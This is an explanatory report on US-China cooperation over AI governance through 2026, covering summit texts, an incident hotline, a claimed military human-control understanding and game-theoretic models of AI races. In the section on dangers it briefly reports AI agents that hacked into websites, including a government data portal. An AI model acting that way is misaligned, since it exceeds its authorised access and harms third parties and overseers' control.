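# Great-power cooperation on AI governance: feasibility, institutions and obstacles

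## What would an order with security as its floor and cooperation as its rule look like?

Great-power cooperation on AI governance is the attempt by rival major states, above all the United States and China, to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence together. It can range from occasional meetings of officials to a treaty with inspectors. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject at all three of their meetings in 2026, and they are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. So far they have mostly promised to talk and to warn each other. Whether these promises could lead to a lasting order depends partly on what counts as an order, and people who argue about this often mean different things by the word.

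Both governments worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building and running these systems takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Compute interests governments because officials can count chips or stop them at a border, which they can't do with ideas. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting out a technology abroad, rely on this. The US government decides which processors the American firm Nvidia may sell to Chinese buyers. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, written after the November meeting, the H200 is the best chip those buyers can get under licence.

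In official documents, the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term Trump coined after complaining on social media about the word "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese texts of the same agreements use "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

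The American and Chinese governments dominate the question of cooperation mainly because their companies build most of the leading systems. *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (ChinaFile, 2026), a discussion among China specialists, credits American firms with a narrow lead in models and a dominant position in advanced chips, and Chinese firms with popular models that anyone may download and arguably a lead in industrial use. One contributor thinks the gap in models is widening. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that neither country can fully deal with the risks alone. If both governments accepted a rule, it would cover most of the leading systems, but a refusal by either would leave a very large gap.

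The other major powers matter in narrower ways. The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act and is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. But RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* finds that the EU's ties with Washington have never become a strategic AI partnership. Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal but no AI developer near the frontier, so it matters mostly on questions involving AI and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes India's aim of offering the developing world its own regulatory model. India has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The United Kingdom is also a member, but it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted in 2023.

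Four dangers give these governments reason to discuss AI. First, terrorists or criminals could misuse a capable model to attack power grids or develop a biological weapon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon ranks such misuse above great-power war as a threat from advanced AI. Second, accidents become more likely when developers hurry, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Third, humans could lose control of systems that act on their own. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recounts a mild case, in which OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had hacked into websites,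 including an Australian government data portal. In a severe case, nobody could correct the system or switch it off. Fourth, AI could lead to military escalation. Commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations, as the analyst Kitsch Liao warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, or a government may attack a rival's AI programme because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the rival is about to gain a decisive weapon.

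Some of these dangers threaten both powers in the same way, as a terrorist with an engineered pathogen threatens both Shanghai and Chicago. In a military crisis, though, each power is the danger to the other. A step that one takes for its own safety can make the other feel less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma.

### The two conditions

In an order with security as its floor and cooperation as its rule, every party is at least as secure as it would be outside it, and the parties handle shared dangers jointly by default. This is a working definition for sorting proposals, and no government has adopted it.

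The floor asks each state to compare its position under an agreement with its position without one. A state may gain less than its rival and still pass the test, unless the rival's larger gain turns into a military threat. And since a rival may cheat, the comparison has to include that possibility. Suppose a government rates its security at 50 with no agreement, at 70 under an agreement that both sides keep, and at 10 under one that its rival secretly breaks. If *p* is the chance of such cheating, the floor holds as long as

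70(1 − *p*) + 10*p* ≥ 50,

that is, as long as *p* is no higher than one in three. The numbers are invented, and a cautious government would weigh the worst case more heavily than a plain average does. Still, the sum locates most of the practical disputes. Better inspection lowers *p*. A state that can catch up quickly after a betrayal is not stuck at 10. And a government that is confident of winning the race alone might put its security without an agreement at 80, in which case not even a perfectly honest rival could offer it enough. All these figures are beliefs, too. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability hangs on what leaders think the technology can do, whatever it can do in fact.

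Today an American official who learns of a dangerous AI incident has to decide whether to tell Beijing at all, and through whom. If cooperation were the rule, the official would tell Beijing by default and would need a reason not to. The official would not first ask what China might give in return on trade or chips.

Neither idea is new. In 1982 the Palme Commission, an international commission on disarmament, introduced the term "common security". SIPRI (1985), the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes the commission's central claim: "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense". The commission went further than treating security as a floor, because it held that one-sided security fails in the long run. The floor is only what an agreement must offer before a wary state should sign it.

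The rule resembles a more recent formula, "constructive strategic stability", which Xi put to Trump in May 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, explains it as stability "with cooperation as the mainstay" and with competition "within proper limits". An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai contrasts this with the Cold War, when stability rested on each side's ability to destroy the other. The White House adopted the phrase, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, shows that the two governments understand it differently. In Washington it tends to mean lowering the risk of conflict, while in Beijing it also means that the United States should respect China's "core interests", Taiwan first among them. The two conditions do not require this, so a state could meet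 both without giving ground on Taiwan.

They also leave the parties free to compete. Companies can fight over customers and armies can keep buying AI. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the Beijing summit, the China scholar Kyle Chan argues that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust or strategic alignment, and can "compete vigorously" while they do so. Export controls are harder to reconcile with this, because Xi sees them as an effort to hold back China's development. But an agreement that left the controls in place would not breach the security floor, since China would face the same controls without an agreement.

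The definition excludes an order built on one side's dominance, in which the leading state makes itself safe by staying ahead and everyone else's safety depends on how the leader chooses to behave. Such an order could be peaceful, and might even be careful with the technology, since a state with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. But it does not give the second-place state the security the definition requires. That state may well judge itself safer outside the order, with an unrestrained programme of its own, and would then have a strong reason to leave.

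American policy reflects much of this thinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI talks, argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, TechRadar reports. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes Washington's turn, within a year, from managing shared risks to competing over technology. When the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department had said at the group's founding that the group did not aim to isolate anyone. Yet the administration keeps negotiating, and Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on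 AI in Shenzhen only days after Washington had moved to tighten its chip controls, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes.

A patchwork of institutions would be enough, with no need for one grand treaty or a world AI agency. It would have to last, and the United States and China would both have to belong to the parts that deal with the gravest dangers. The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", in which institutions overlap and no single one is in charge. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends working field by field (health, cybersecurity, farming) instead of seeking agreement on broad principles first.

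### Five degrees of cooperation

The scale below ranks arrangements for cooperation between states from least to most binding.

1. **Talking.** Officials exchange views and commit themselves to little beyond the next meeting. The example is the US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that the two governments announced in September 2026. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.

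2. **Warning of incidents.** Each government tells the other when something has gone seriously wrong. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for this purpose, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA. If American AI agents strayed into a Chinese power network, such a channel would let Washington say quickly that it had ordered no attack.

3. **Exchanging testing methods.** Each side shows the other how it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, for instance how it finds out whether the model would help a beginner to make a pathogen. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices of this kind, The Straits Times reports.

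4. **Shared prohibitions.** The parties renounce a use of AI, or a kind of system, altogether. The nearest example is the understanding in Shenzhen that AI should not take major military actions on its own. It is a thin one. VOA points out that no written statement contains it, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside that of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which has Xi saying only that AI should remain "under human control".

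5. **Verified limits on development.** Each party accepts a ceiling on what it builds and lets the other check. A limit might cap the compute that anyone may use to train a single system, with inspectors or tamper-proof devices in the data centres. The United States and China have agreed nothing like this for AI, and the tools are immature: the American think tank IFP is still recommending that government and industry build prototypes, including a first "fully verifiable data center".

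Incident warnings are a typical confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon or technology. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes roughly this progression from modest measures to stricter ones. The two countries would start with regular exchanges between technical experts and leave "red lines", or agreed prohibitions, until a minimum of trust has returned.

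The risk to security does not rise evenly with the level of commitment. Exchanging testing methods commits nobody to anything, but it can give away knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research can advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for deliberate harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a technical lead of even a few months might matter, and therefore considers it safer to discuss where red lines should lie than to swap technical insights. A government that puts security first could thus reasonably discuss prohibitions before it compares laboratory methods.

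At the most ambitious level of cooperation, verification itself threatens security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors verifying a limit would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Chan told reporters in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

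An order could meet both conditions without going that far. Dialogue alone would not be enough. Reliable warnings, common tests and a few prohibitions might suffice against terrorists and many accidents, where both governments want the same outcome and neither gains much by cheating. These measures would do less about a race in which each side builds ever more powerful systems because it expects the other to. If the race itself makes loss of control or war likely, only limits on development address the cause, and a state will accept those limits only if it can detect cheating or recover from it in time.

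## What have the major powers agreed so far?

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to a limit on AI development. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, they joined one declaration with many other countries, held two known rounds of official talks on AI, and issued a handful of statements around meetings of their presidents. These are political commitments, not treaties, so a government that breaks one may lose credibility but does not violate any law. They differ in weight because some are supported by matching statements from both governments, while one rests on what a single American official told a television channel.

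### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The first common text is the Bletchley Declaration, issued at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intends it. By signing, the United States, China and India all accepted the same description of the danger. Russia took no part. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but they accepted no obligations with deadlines, and each country remained free to regulate as it liked.

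Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and the two governments issued no joint text.

The makeup of the delegations was part of the trouble. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings describes as a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Chinese agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet also took part in supporting roles. It also finds that Beijing saw the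 dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

Sun (2026) gives Geneva too much credit in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, an essay published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, by arguing that it made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. No second round followed before Biden left office. Officials began planning one only in the summer of 2026, more than two years after Geneva, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described it as the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration.

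When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting. It remains the clearest limit on AI that the two powers have affirmed together.

The statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out software that might sort satellite images, warn of an incoming attack or draw up a commander's options, any of which could sway a president's decision even though it formally remains his own. Sun summarises the statement more broadly, as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control. But he also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (the networks that carry warnings up to leaders and orders down from them) unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides divide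 these systems into separate steps and look for the danger in each, but they have published no list of such steps and dangers.

The Lima statement included no way to verify compliance. It was probably easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make the launch decision. A statement by one president also does not bind the next. Sun argues, however, that Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president leaves room to extend the Lima statement, first to the other nuclear powers and then to other strategic weapons. He adds that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI where it benefited both.

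### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced little on AI beyond an agreement to hold talks. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had exchanged views on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. He gave no date and did not say who would lead the talks.

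Over the summer the United States put Bessent in charge. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve anything major, the Washington Examiner reported. He expected the two sides to try to agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Most of the later agreement seems to date from that day, leaving the presidents only to approve it when Xi reached Washington on 23 September. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had settled on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents, and that he wanted to begin work on protocols for runaway agents and non-state attackers. The Chinese press gave the meeting very little space.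 China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains a single sentence on AI, after several about trade.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at the Geneva talks in 2024. The new dialogue falls under the two countries' trade consultations and is led by Bessent and He, the lead trade negotiators, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This is practical because the two men meet often and have their presidents' confidence. But because they also negotiate tariffs, it is harder to keep AI warnings out of the bargaining over trade.

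The two presidents spoke about AI differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi called for AI to develop "always under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the talks, Xi also said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither government's list of results includes that offer.

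### The September texts compared

The two governments signed no common document, and each published its own list after the visit. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China published its eight-point list on 26 September, and CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces it in full. AI is the seventh point. This section uses the official English version of that point, as quoted by ChinaTechNews.

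| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
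| Incident channel | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | Not among the eight points |

The two passages are so similar that the negotiators must have worked from a shared draft, or something like one. Both list a dialogue, a further exchange and a channel. This similarity is significant because governments often give accounts of the same summit that barely overlap.

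The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless. After Trump announced that Xi liked "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it did not adopt the term. The difference could matter if the two governments ever wrote a rule, because they would have to agree on which systems it covered. Triolo had hoped for at least an agreed meaning of "frontier AI model", but these passages define neither that term nor "incident". Berkowitz noted at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent has since spoken of "serious" ones, but neither September text contains that word.

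"By November" could mean before the month starts or before it ends, though the Chinese Commerce Ministry's version was "before the end of November". In English, both governments promised an "exchange", which could be a conversation between the presidents. The Chinese original promises the next *duihua*, or dialogue, the same word it uses for the new body, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a "next round". Those words suggest a proper session of officials. The Commerce Ministry counts a session in September as the first, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as "inaugural".

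Two other results bear on AI indirectly. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention soon, according to CCTV News. Officers might well use such a crisis line if an AI system caused a clash, although the memorandum is not an AI agreement. The White House also changed how it describes the overall relationship. In May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit, the two countries were to build strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The September version reads "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", in the same order as the Chinese text. Since Beijing understands the formula to include respect for its core interests, the added word is a small gain for China, at least in wording.

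### Shenzhen, 19 November

Expectations for the third meeting were higher. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to discuss testing methods and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far the two sides' interests coincide. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit, three days after the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips.

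This time the governments did not produce matching lists. The American version comes from an interview that Bessent gave CNBC the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. He put the agreement in three ways:

- that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
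- that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. The first would cover even the software that assigns drones to streets. The last covers only the start of a large operation. Machines could choose the targets after that, so an army could follow the last rule while routinely breaking the first. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have weighed each phrase, but there is no written version to check his words against.

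In the Chinese version, which Global Times (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Bessent reports an agreement between the two presidents concerning armies, whereas the Chinese report describes a proposal by Xi about AI in general. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, so the Chinese account records no new commitment. It includes remarks by Trump on Taiwan and US-China relations, but none on AI.

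The two accounts don't contradict each other. A commitment to keep all AI under human control would cover military AI, so Beijing could accept Bessent's sentence without changing its position. The presidents may have said what he reports and chosen not to write it down, or he may have made a vaguer conversation sound more definite. After the 2024 Lima meeting, the nuclear commitment appeared in both governments' accounts, but the only evidence of a commitment at Shenzhen is Bessent's word. Trump's remarks do little to clarify this. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

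Even on Bessent's account, the understanding leaves its main terms open. TechRadar points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. An invasion is clearly major. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity might be too, as might an automated air defence battle that ends before leaders can discuss it.

The word "involved" is also unclear. It could describe an officer who approves every strike, one who approved the whole plan the night before, or one who can only halt the plan and may have only thirty seconds to overrule a machine that has been right all week.

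Neither government has explained how anyone would know whether the other was keeping to the understanding. The wreckage of a ship does not show whether a captain or a program chose to fire on it. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the agreement because the two were unrelated. That is hard to accept as stated, since armies want AI partly because it acts faster than people do. A commander who waits for a human decision gives up some of that speed without knowing whether the enemy is doing the same.

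### The missing November session

In addition to the summit, the two governments had promised an exchange on AI in November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss it, according to Now Finance. The Taiwanese news site udn later reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met, and that the two teams had been in contact several times about the agenda and who would attend.

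As of early December 2026, no report has emerged that this session took place, and no second source confirms the date. Officials may still have met quietly, since China Daily gave the September round just one sentence. Or the two governments may regard the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times read the White House text from the start. In that case they kept their word, but a few minutes between two presidents with a long list of other business can't replace a session between officials, who would have to settle questions such as what counts as an incident.

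The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami. Around the beginning of December, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and the two would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The known business is trade. AsiaOne reports that the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January, were left for Miami. No AI agreement has been announced for the meeting so far.

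### Where each step belongs on the scale

On the five-degree scale, the record looks like this.

| Step | Form | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Common text of 28 countries and the EU | Talking |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Meeting of officials, no joint text | Talking |
| Lima, November 2024 | Commitment in both governments' accounts | Shared prohibition |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue | Talking |
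| Washington, September 2026 | Closely matching texts | Talking, plus a promise to warn of incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's interview; Chinese report of Xi's words | Shared prohibition according to Bessent, talking according to the Chinese report |

The two powers have not moved up this scale in order. Their renunciation in the Lima statement came in 2024, nearly two years before they agreed even to warn each other, and the warning channel was still not working in mid-November. A government can easily renounce something it never meant to do, as long as nobody checks. Running a channel is harder, because officials have to staff it every day and, sooner or later, admit to a rival that something has gone wrong. The Lima statement, and the Shenzhen understanding if it exists, therefore rank high on the scale by subject but have probably changed less in practice than a working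 channel would.

No report shows that the exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expected, has begun.

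## Why would rivals cooperate on AI at all?

Rivals cooperate when each expects to be safer or better off for it, even without liking or trusting each other. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built on this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), written during the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. This definition includes treaties with inspectors, as well as cases where two governments each hold back a weapon because they expect the other to do the same.

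### The security dilemma

Such cooperation is hard even between states that only want to be left alone, because of the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. A state can protect itself without alarming anyone if defenders have the advantage and the weapons look different. But when attackers have the advantage and the weapons look the same, even a peaceful state has to arm as if it meant to strike first, and its neighbours have to assume that it does.

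With AI, defence and attack are hard to tell apart. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. The company set up a project to help selected organisations strengthen their systems. By July the project had grown to 150 members in 15 countries, according to Brookings. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A model that finds weaknesses for engineers to fix can also find them for intruders to exploit. Chinese officials therefore can't tell from outside whether the Americans will use it for defence or attack, and Americans would have the same doubt if China got the model.

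### One round of the race

A small example shows when restraint makes sense. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint, such as holding back a new system until it passes safety tests, and racing ahead. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each government, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
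| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back on AI, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help in a single round, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain by racing.

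Now suppose that an unsafe race also endangers the winner, so that racing alone is worth only 3. Each government then prefers to restrain if the other does (4 against 3) and to race if the other races (2 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A government's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. If that chance is *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraint is better once *q* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should still race, even if both sides want to stop. But inspections and reassurance can succeed in this game, because neither side wants to cheat if it believes the other will restrain.

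Much of the disagreement about AI cooperation concerns which of these games the powers are playing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that they could end up playing the second. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the lone racer in the example above faced that risk and rated a catastrophe at −2, only a little worse than the 0 for being left behind, its payoff would fall below 4. With a rating of about −8, its payoff would fall to 3.

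The 15 per cent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, not a survey result. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Even so, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause "currently appears limited". In their model, near-equal rivals tend to race. They also describe what they call subversion, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the weaker state uses the pause to catch up.

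Greater danger may not be enough to make people careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while the experimenters varied the maximum risk. Their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Governments have advisers and more time to decide than the participants did, but they also face pressure from voters and generals when their country is behind.

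### Many rounds, or a last one

Governments interact repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even in the first game. Suppose each government announces that it will show restraint as long as the other does, but will race forever if the other races once. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a government that races. A government that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round.

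How much those losses matter depends on how much the government cares about the future. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain of 1 when *d* is one third or more. That condition is easy to meet, since cheating is worthwhile only if the government discounts the next round by more than two thirds.

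The calculation assumes that the victim notices at once. If the cheater gets 5 for two rounds before the other side responds, *d* has to be at least 0.58. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms and shows that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But when firms cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that another will give up first.

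Repetition cannot sustain restraint if a single round of racing alone gives the racer a permanent advantage, worth 5 in every later round. The threatened punishment then never comes, and a government that cares more about the future has even more reason to cheat. If a one-round lead becomes permanent with probability *w*, restraint requires *d*(1 − *w*) to be at least one third. When *w* is one half, *d* must be at least two thirds, and when *w* is two thirds or more, no government that discounts the future at all will hold back.

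Much therefore depends on whether AI could give one country a lead that its rival can never counter. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state destroy the weapons of a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI still has its nuclear deterrent, and the game between the rivals continues. A government that does not believe him may still act as if the next round were the last. Its choice also depends on how much time it would have to respond after a rival's breakout.

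### Models of an AI race

In these examples a government either restrains itself or races, whereas real developers choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

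If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *μ* is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. For two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving *e* reduces that chance to zero. With five teams and both values at 1, the chance is 80 per cent. A larger *μ* also helps, because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

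The surprising part concerns information. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = ½, *μ* = ½ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. In the first row, where enmity is strong and skill matters a lot, close races cause more danger than weak winners, so making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private. In the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more, making capabilities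 public is less dangerous than keeping them private.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, a state with score *kᵢ* beats one with score *kⱼ* with probability

e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little and states stay careful. As *m* rises, the danger usually rises with it.

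Public knowledge of capabilities may lead rivals to relax if they discover they are far apart, or to drop their precautions if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6.

They illustrate this with four historical cases. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. Without proof of the real numbers, the Americans believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the two countries were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower sped up an American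 satellite programme he had treated as less urgent. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't set off a race. Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and didn't try to catch up.

These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, because there is only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance. A failed satellite launch is also very different from a disaster that affects every state.

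The result still bears on the disagreement between Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps believes the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself causes the danger. The model supports Kreps on transparency as long as small leads do not decide the race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress, which is when transparency about capabilities becomes dangerous. Speed may therefore undo the benefits of transparency, especially between two countries whose best AI models are close in capability.

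In both models, the dangerous information is about who is ahead. Two governments can warn each other of accidents or explain how they run a safety test without revealing who is ahead.

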